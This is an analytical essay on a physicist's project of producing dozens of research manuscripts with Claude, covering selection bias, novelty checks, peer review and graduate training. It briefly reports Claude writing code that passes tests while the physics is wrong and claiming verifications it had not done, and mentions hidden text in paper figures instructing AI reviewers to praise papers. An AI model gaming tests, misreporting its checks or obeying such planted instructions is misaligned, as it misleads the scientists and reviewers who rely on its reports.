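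Dropping candidates can also raise the error rate among those that remain, because a wrong answer often looks more surprising than a right one and so is more likely to be kept. Suppose Claude answered all 400 questions and got 20 wrong, an error rate of 5 percent. If half of the wrong answers but only 7 percent of the right ones looked striking enough to pursue, Schwartz would keep 10 wrong answers and about 27 right ones, and the error rate among his manuscripts would be 27 percent.

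A good check removes most of this danger. If it caught nine in ten of the wrong answers, only one would remain among the 27 right ones, and the error rate would fall below 4 percent. The number of discarded candidates hardly matters for the Feynman integrals, because each must match independent values to thirty digits. It matters much more for the claim that gene conversion explains 95 percent of a pattern in human DNA. Many things could produce an impressive percentage, and no comparable check exists.

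Schwartz could settle much of this by publishing the list of 400 with a line on why he dropped each one. The list would also help other scientists, since a biologist about to spend a month on one of the failed ideas could see that Claude had already tried it.

### Whether the results are new

A manuscript can be correct and still repeat something another scientist published years ago. The team has to search the literature to rule this out, and AI is worse at this than one would expect from its general knowledge.

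In *No. 036* of The Hallway Track, a newsletter on AI and science, Torres (2026) summarises a test by René Bekkers of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Bekkers asked fifteen AI search tools to find 48 known replication studies on charitable giving. The best tool found about a third, and all fifteen together found only half. Longer prompts with explanations and examples did not help.

A researcher who used all fifteen search tools would still miss a result's only forerunner about half the time, if the tools did no better than this. Physics papers may be easier to find than replications in a small area of social science, and an agent that reads papers and follows their references may do better than a search tool. But Claude's first forest result had a close forerunner in Ryan Chisholm's work, and some of the fifteen integrals that Schwartz believes are new may have forerunners too.

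This also helps explain why the co-authors matter so much. An expert has usually read the main papers in a field over many years and can often recognize a familiar result within minutes, so asking one is probably the easiest way to check novelty.

### Where the manuscripts stand

Zinner noted that the team was still verifying the manuscripts when the toolkit came out. Schwartz's references link to the seventeen companion manuscripts as files on the project's website, not in a journal or on a preprint server. This is a quick way to publish, but an author can replace a file on a website without leaving a trace, whereas preprint servers keep every version. Scientists who want to build on a result should therefore save the copy they used.

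Schwartz and colleagues released the economics paper in a more conventional venue, the working paper series of the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates papers for comment before peer review. Economists read this series closely, so they have a fair chance of catching a serious mistake in the paper. The team has also set up a public site for the project's materials, so critics can examine the code as well as the conclusions.

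It is too early to learn much from citations, because a scientist who started using one of the formulas in October is unlikely to have finished a paper by December. Specialists' opinions are more informative, but the ones DeepTech深科技 reports in detail come from O'Dwyer and Desai, who both joined the project. Tyler Cowen, who was outside the project, blogged about the economics paper, but he mainly discussed how AI might change economics, not whether the flagged articles really contain discrepancies.

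The Voynich study most obviously needs another look, because there is now evidence that the book's pages are bound in the wrong order.

The most convincing sign that the manuscripts matter would be outsiders using their results, because that would show that somebody wanted the answers for their own sake. A geneticist might compare one of the standard programs with the exact spectra and find that it fails on large samples, or a physicist might use one of the new integrals in a collider prediction.

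### What 936 studies by AI agents suggest

Schwartz's 36 manuscripts come from one physicist and the people he recruited. *A Society of AI Scientists*, published by Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors on 19 November 2026, provides a far larger sample. According to Torres, 936 autonomous agents worked for twelve weeks across 35 human-run laboratories. They produced 936 studies with code and data, and exchanged 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had set up themselves.

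Raters then compared the agents' studies with recent preprints by human scientists, without knowing which were which. They scored the agents' work higher for rigour and for keeping its claims in proportion to the evidence, but lower for novelty and significance.

This closely matches what Schwartz found when he took Claude's results to experts. It is also better evidence than his anecdotes, because the sample is large and the raters had no reason to please a colleague. The researchers released the full archive of papers, code, reviews and messages, so outsiders can examine the failures as well as the successes. Schwartz's project has published no similar record of the candidates it dropped.

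High scores for rigour still warrant some caution. A rater can see whether a paper reports its methods carefully and mentions its limitations, but finding a wrong formula may take days. Claude's first draft in December 2025 looked professional until Schwartz read it closely. A model that has learned what careful science looks like could score well even if it made more mistakes than people do. Raters may also have recognised some of the agents' papers from their style, which would weaken the blinding.

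The agents worked autonomously, whereas people supervised Claude and redirected several of the projects. If Schwartz is right about experts, their involvement should especially raise the scores for novelty and significance. The score for rigour might rise less, since he already relies on programs for the numbers.

Reviewers could run a small test of whether the expert co-authors improved the work. With the names removed, they could score the six companion manuscripts with co-authors and the five that Schwartz wrote alone on health, air quality and texts, comparing each with recent preprints from its own field. If the co-authors made no difference, the chance that all six would score above all five is only 1 in 462, so a result that clear would be informative despite the small numbers. It wouldn't fully prove that the experts had improved the work, because they may have chosen to join the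 more promising projects.

The number of manuscripts Schwartz produced over the summer no longer looks exceptional. The 35 laboratories averaged about 27 studies each in roughly the same time. If any laboratory with enough computing can produce dozens of rigorous but unexciting papers in a season, the number of manuscripts is poor evidence for his method, and a case for it has to rest on their quality.

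Some scientists use the models in nearly the opposite way. Torres describes a preprint on quantum gravity by Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford, who worked back and forth with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for many months and used roughly 400 million tokens, about eleven times as many as Schwartz's December paper took. Quantum gravity is the kind of deep conceptual problem that Schwartz found Claude no help with. If the preprint is correct, it could matter more to physics than all 36 manuscripts together. It could also turn out to be wrong after months of work, a loss that is much less likely when the effort is spread over many small problems with checkable answers.

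### Who will check all this

Writing papers faster does not give anyone more time to review them. If each of the 36 manuscripts needs two reviewers for a day each, reviewing them all would take 72 working days, slightly more than there are in the three months. At the same rate, the 936 agent studies would take 1,872 days, or more than eight years of one person's working time.

In *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, Ananya (2026) describes peer review as being in crisis and AI as a possible remedy with problems of its own. Some authors are already exploiting those problems. Torres reports that the researcher Nick Brown found hidden text in the figures of published papers instructing AI reviewers to give a positive assessment.

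Schwartz has a good reply for part of his output, which is that exact answers are easy to check. A reviewer can test one of the Feynman integrals by running two scripts. This check is also much harder to fool than an AI reviewer, because instructions hidden in a figure don't affect a program that compares two numbers. If every paper came with such a test, journals could run it automatically and reject failing papers before anyone read them.

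The reply is weaker for the rest of a reviewer's job, which is to judge whether the equations fit the question, whether the result is new and whether it matters. If checking the calculation takes half of a reviewer's time and a script makes it instant, a group that goes from four papers a year to 36 still creates four and a half times as much work for reviewers. For the manuscripts on the forest and the human genomes, checking the calculation is probably much less than half of the job.

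A formal check can also cover less than the result it accompanies. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a paper that determines how quickly the work of multiplying large matrices must grow with their size. Its theorem allows methods that use division, but Torres points out that the computer-checked version covers only methods without it. This gap is probably harmless, since Volker Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions from such calculations without adding much computation. But a reviewer has to notice the gap and know about Strassen's result, and the program's report of success won't help with either. The equivalent mistake in BootLoops would be to certify an answer to a slightly different question from the one being studied.

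A proof can be verified before people understand it. Levent Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, exists only as code for the proof checker Lean, so three mathematicians have proposed a public project to simplify it and turn it into a proof that people can read. Although a computer has checked that the proof is valid, understanding it may take many mathematicians a long time. The fifth-order equation for the Watson integral is a much smaller example of the same problem. A reader can confirm the identity behind it by differentiation without learning why it is true.

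Authors could share the burden by reviewing in proportion to what they submit. Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam uses this rule in MoltJournal, an experimental preprint server for AI agents, where an agent can publish only after writing reviews that an editor considers adequate. If people owed two reviews per manuscript, Schwartz and his 19 collaborators would owe 72 for their 36 manuscripts, or fewer than four each, which is reasonable for a productive summer. A laboratory with one scientist and 27 agents would owe 54, and might decide to submit only its best work.

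## What scientists should learn if Claude does the technical work

A laboratory with one scientist and 27 agents would also train no students. "I still don't know how to train graduate students," Schwartz writes in *Claude-shaped science*, as Zinner reports. He said much the same in March, and the worry has grown since. He now gives Claude tasks he might once have given a student, such as writing the missing code for a published method. He also considers a Python course for engineers unnecessary, although he would have recommended one two years ago.

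In his March essay, Schwartz explained how such tasks help train theory students in his department. Students mostly take classes in their first year. In the second, they get a well-defined project with established methods and a guaranteed result, so that they can make mistakes where he can easily spot them. From the third year on, they work on open-ended problems, where they have to decide which approximations matter and sometimes realise that the original question was wrong. He judged that models had reached the first-year level around August 2025 and the second-year level by December. Claude can therefore do the projects that prepare students for open-ended work, which Schwartz still wanted people to do.

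### Schwartz's advice in March and October

In March, Schwartz advised students in every field to take language models seriously and use them regularly to learn what they do well and badly. He warned them not to try a model once, catch it making something up, and then wait for a better version.

Schwartz recommended experimental work to students who wanted a scientific career, because Claude can't find out what is in a human cell by computing alone. Experimenters also do a lot of manual work that would be very hard to automate, such as tightening a part by feel inside a cramped vacuum chamber.

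Schwartz valued taste above other abilities. He argued that solutions get the credit while problems are hard to solve, but that good ideas distinguish great work once everyone has technical strength. He expected AI to outperform people in every field in about ten years. He thought theoretical physics might then survive, like music theory or French literature, as a subject for people who enjoy thinking in a certain way.

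In October, Schwartz advised working scientists to choose problems that suit the model and find an expert to judge the results. This advice is less helpful to students, because choosing a good Claude-shaped problem takes some of the taste they haven't yet developed, and a specialist is more likely to reply to a Harvard professor than to a second-year student.

### Whether engineers still need a Python course

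Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions gives Schwartz some support on programming. People in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers, and people with more expertise in a task's subject succeeded more often. A bridge engineer might therefore gain more from another course on bridges than from one on Python.

But the study counted a session as a success if there was evidence such as passing tests or saved work. In December, Claude wrote code that could pass a test even if the physics was wrong, and a user who couldn't read the code might have counted that as a success. This is a good reason to learn to read Python, which probably takes less time than learning to write it fluently.

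A programming course can also help students find out whether they like programming. A teacher writing in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, designed one for this purpose. The students often arrive afraid of programming, and some later use code in their own research. Students who have only asked Claude for finished programs may never find out whether they enjoy writing their own.

### The case for routine work

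The astrophysicist Minas Karamanis responded to Schwartz's March essay in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), which tells a story about two doctoral students, Alice and Bob. A new professor gives them similar projects. Each project would take the professor a month or two and should take a student about a year. Alice reads the papers herself, gets stuck and debugs her own code. Bob has an agent summarise the papers, fix the code and write the article. Each student publishes one sound paper, and the professor can't tell their weekly updates apart.

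By the end of the year, Alice can write a statistical model from scratch and tell from a plot when something is wrong. Without his agent, Bob can do no more than he could at the start. Karamanis concludes that the project was only a means of producing a scientist.

Schwartz's estimates support this. He thought the December calculation would have taken him far longer with a student than alone, so a professor who wanted only the result would have worked alone even before Claude existed. Claude's speed therefore doesn't remove the reason for giving a student the project, although a professor who needs results soon now loses more time by doing so.

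Karamanis writes that for a beginner, "the grunt work is the work". The boring and the important parts are mixed together, and a student may not know until years later which afternoon of debugging taught her something. He thinks decades of doing similar calculations by hand allowed Schwartz to catch Claude's errors, for example by questioning a logarithm that looked out of place. Karamanis expects stronger models to handle more kinds of problems, but says they will still need a supervisor who knows what the answer should look like.

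Karamanis uses AI agents regularly and accepts many uses of them, such as trying out ideas on a model or asking it for a forgotten plotting command. He objects to letting the model choose the methods, decide what the data mean or write the argument. He says his colleagues use agents well because they learned to do the work first. Heiss, a political scientist who teaches with R and Python, asked himself whether it was hypocritical to use AI while telling students not to. By Karamanis's reasoning it isn't, because Heiss already has the expertise his students are trying to acquire.

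Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *What My Thirty-Year-Old Algorithm Taught an AI*, the astrophysicist Andrew Jaffe describes working with Claude as a delight, but found that good results depended heavily on his own experience. He concludes that universities should keep training people. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* is concerned with whole disciplines, which pass on judgement partly by teaching students to formulate problems.

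### Objections to Karamanis

Karamanis writes as if Schwartz had overlooked the value of routine work for beginners. Boxo Barks' *The machines are not, in fact, fine* (2026), a hostile critique of the essay, points out that Schwartz called such work one of the main ways graduate students learn.

According to the same critique, the story contradicts itself, because Bob should have failed if only an expert can get a correct paper out of Claude. One answer is that Bob could publish a correct paper without much judgement of his own because he had an experienced supervisor and a project whose solution was almost known. His lack of judgement would become obvious when he had to supervise someone else. But Bob is invented, so his story isn't evidence that real students who use agents learn as little as he did.

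*What AI Physicists Are Missing and What They Aren't* (2026), a post on von Hippel's physics blog 4gravitons, agrees with much of Karamanis's argument but objects that not all suffering is educational. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler calculated the digits of numbers by hand. Physics students no longer have to do this, and they still turn out all right.

Scientists can therefore give up some routine work without harm, but it is hard to know which. Even useful practice doesn't teach everything. Schwartz spent weeks on code that Claude reproduced in about twenty minutes, and he had never come across the better algorithm Claude suggested. Zinner notes that this doesn't show what else Schwartz learned in those weeks.

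### Schwartz's own record

Schwartz's summer is a rough test of Karamanis's argument because Schwartz could judge Claude's claims in physics but not in other fields, according to DeepTech深科技.

Karamanis would predict this, but routine work isn't the only possible reason. Schwartz had also spent decades reading physics papers, teaching the subject and talking to other physicists.

These experiences probably teach different things. Someone who has done many similar calculations is more likely to notice a stray logarithm. James O'Dwyer saw that ecologists would be unimpressed by the first forest result because he knew what they already believed. People learn that from papers, seminars and colleagues, and a year of debugging would hardly help. Someone practiced at calculation can also miss errors, as Schwartz at first did with the most serious one in the December paper.

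Exact checks also reduce the need for this kind of experience. A student can run two scripts to test a formula for a Feynman integral, even if she doesn't know what the answer should look like. Karamanis's argument is therefore weaker for the problems BootLoops handles best, and much stronger for the analysis of tree counts or human genomes, where a mistake in the setup may not show in the output.

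Models are also getting better at catching experts' mistakes. *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* (Чанг, 2026), a Russian translation of a New York Times article, describes a test by the physicist Suvrat Raju and Praneeth Netrapalli of Google DeepMind. They collected 50 unpublished physics problems that would each take an expert about a day. On some problems, OpenAI's Astra gave a different answer from the expert's and defended its answer. When the experts rechecked their work, they repeatedly found small errors, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

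For calculations of this size, an expert with years of practice may no longer be more reliable than the model. But the experts still had to recheck their own calculations and recognise their mistakes. Bob could not have settled such a disagreement without asking another model.

### Learning by supervising a model

Supervising a model may also teach judgement. Claude was bad at estimating how long a calculation would take, and Zinner reports that Schwartz gradually developed his own sense of whether Claude was making progress. He used this sense to decide whether to leave a slow calculation running or demand a different approach.

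This knowledge is useful, but it is mostly about Claude, and Schwartz already had decades of experience in physics when he started. In March he also wrote that he never got stuck any more and was constantly learning. Karamanis would worry about a beginner who never got stuck, because he thinks students learn mainly from being confused and resolving the confusion themselves.

A better argument for supervision is that it could give students far more practice. Schwartz thought a student who didn't know the standard cross-checks might need two weeks for each one. Claude did each in about five minutes, so almost a hundred would fit in a working day. If a student had to predict each result before seeing it, she could see more right and wrong calculations in a month than Alice did in a year.

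A student would learn from checking Claude's results only if she found out which ones were wrong, and she can't always rely on Claude to tell her, because it sometimes claims to have verified things it hasn't. A teacher could get around this by putting five errors into a correct derivation and asking the student to find them. Schwartz already tests his programs similarly, with planted controls.

Many students want to work with models. Igor Klebanov, a physicist at Princeton, told the New York Times that his students talk to AI practically round the clock. Michael Brenner of Harvard wishes he were a graduate student now, though he also leads scientific research on AI at Google. This enthusiasm doesn't show how much students are learning. A student who asks why each step of a derivation works should learn a lot more than one who spends the same time asking for the finished derivation.

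### What authorship records and dissertations show

In the *Nature* study of 41 million papers, those that used AI had about two junior authors instead of nearly three, or 31 percent fewer, according to Zinner. Junior scientists who adopted AI became project leaders about 1.4 years sooner, by an estimate that treats a paper's last author as its leader.

Fewer juniors per paper does not necessarily mean fewer trainees, because the scientists who used AI also published about three times as many papers. If a laboratory goes from one paper with three juniors to three papers with two each, the places for juniors on papers rise from three to six, though the same two people may fill them all. It is also hard to tell whether using AI led to the earlier promotions, because ambitious juniors may have been more likely to adopt it.

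The larger problem is that most of the papers predate generative AI. Using AI then often meant training a program on your own data, which required programming and statistics. Junior scientists who did this were learning technical skills, but a student who asks Claude for a finished analysis may be avoiding them. The study can't show what happens to that student, and author lists don't record what anyone learned.

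A more recent study by Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, covers about 226,000 people who completed doctorates in science and engineering at US universities between 2019 and May 2026. The researchers ran the dissertation abstracts through a commercial AI-text detector, then linked the graduates to their LinkedIn profiles.

Gross and colleagues found no AI writing in dissertations from before 2023, but found it in 29 percent of those from 2026. Fewer than 5 percent of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any use of AI. Among graduates of the same programme in the same year, those whose dissertations contained AI-written text were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. Gross and colleagues conclude that AI appears to be displacing part of the work through which students develop expertise.

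The same pattern could appear even if AI did no harm. Students who plan to leave academia have less reason to care about the prose of a dissertation that few people will read, so they may be more likely to let AI write it. Suppose that half of 100 students want to stay in academic research, half want to leave for industry, and all get the career they want. If 20 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second let AI write for them, only a third of the AI users will become academics, compared with 57 percent of the others.

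Writing is also only part of research. Students from non-English-speaking countries used AI more, and some may have done every calculation themselves and needed help only with the English. But language can't be the whole explanation, because the link with careers was strongest among students from the United States.

### How an experiment could test this

Experiments are better suited to this question because the researcher, not the student, decides who uses AI. They should also distinguish between ways of using AI.

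Bob had his agent fix his code and explain a statistical method, and he would probably have learned more from the explanation than from the code. The results of an experiment on classroom exercises might not apply to research, because a doctoral project lasts much longer and often has no answer key.

A direct test would be to randomly assign new doctoral students to do their first project by hand or with an agent. A year later, the researchers would give them all a flawed draft like Claude's from December and see who found the central error without help. If 70 percent of the students who worked by hand and 40 percent of those who used the agent found it, a study with 40 students in each group would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A third group could use the agent only for explanations. The agent would be out of date by the end, but it would still be useful to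 know how much a year of practice by hand helps.

### Testing whether authors understand their work

If a finished paper is no longer evidence that its authors understand it, institutions could test the authors' understanding separately. For example, a conference could ask for a video of an author explaining the work.

A video would be a fairly weak test, since an author could read an explanation that a model wrote. If only one author had to appear, a professor could speak for a student who understands very little. This problem is older than AI. Schwartz said in March that graduate students are often authors of papers they can't fully understand, and that everyone holds the professor responsible for mistakes.

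Hiring committees could test people individually, for example by reading only three of each candidate's recent papers and asking about them in an interview. A candidate with twenty recent papers would gain nothing from the other seventeen, so Bob would have less reason to let an agent write them. Interviewers can also ask follow-up questions, which are much harder to prepare for with a script.

Bresnahan (2026) argues in *LLMs and the work of science* that the number of papers was a poor measure of a scientist's contribution long before language models. He wants to know whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether the authors understand their work and take responsibility for it.

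University courses face the same problem. In *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework*, Kästner (2026) describes an upper-level course on building software around machine learning, usually with 100 to 170 students. Because agents could do every assignment, he stopped using homework to test understanding. He now relies on exams, conversations with teaching assistants and video demonstrations, although he admits that some of these changes go against research-backed teaching practices.

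Kästner barely changed what he wants students to learn, because the course was always about engineering trade-offs, risks and teamwork. He considers himself lucky that it isn't an introductory course. A teacher who mainly wants students to write working Python has a harder decision.

### Where Schwartz and Karamanis agree and differ

Both men use AI in their own research, and they agree on more than the titles of their essays suggest:

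| Skill | Schwartz | Karamanis |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a wrong answer | Essential, and it takes expertise in the field | Essential, and it comes from years of doing the work |
| Choosing a good problem | The skill that will distinguish great scientists | A skill no agent can provide |
| Writing up an argument | Still enjoys writing his papers, because it helps him think | Scientists should not leave the argument to a model |
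| Programming | Engineers no longer need a Python course | Students learn by debugging their own code |
| Long calculations | Gladly leaves them to Claude, though students learn from them | Beginners have to do them |
| Working with models | Students at every level should start now | Safe after training, risky as a substitute for it |

Karamanis and Schwartz differ most about timing. Karamanis wants students to learn the work before they delegate it, while Schwartz wants them to get to know the models immediately and admits he can't say how students will then learn the rest.

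A department could try to satisfy both. Students would do their first project by hand, and Claude could explain things but not write the code or do the calculations. In the second, Claude would do the technical work and the students would have to find its mistakes. Supervisors would have to wait about a year for a first result that Claude might produce in two weeks, and they would need funding that pays for training students as well as producing papers.
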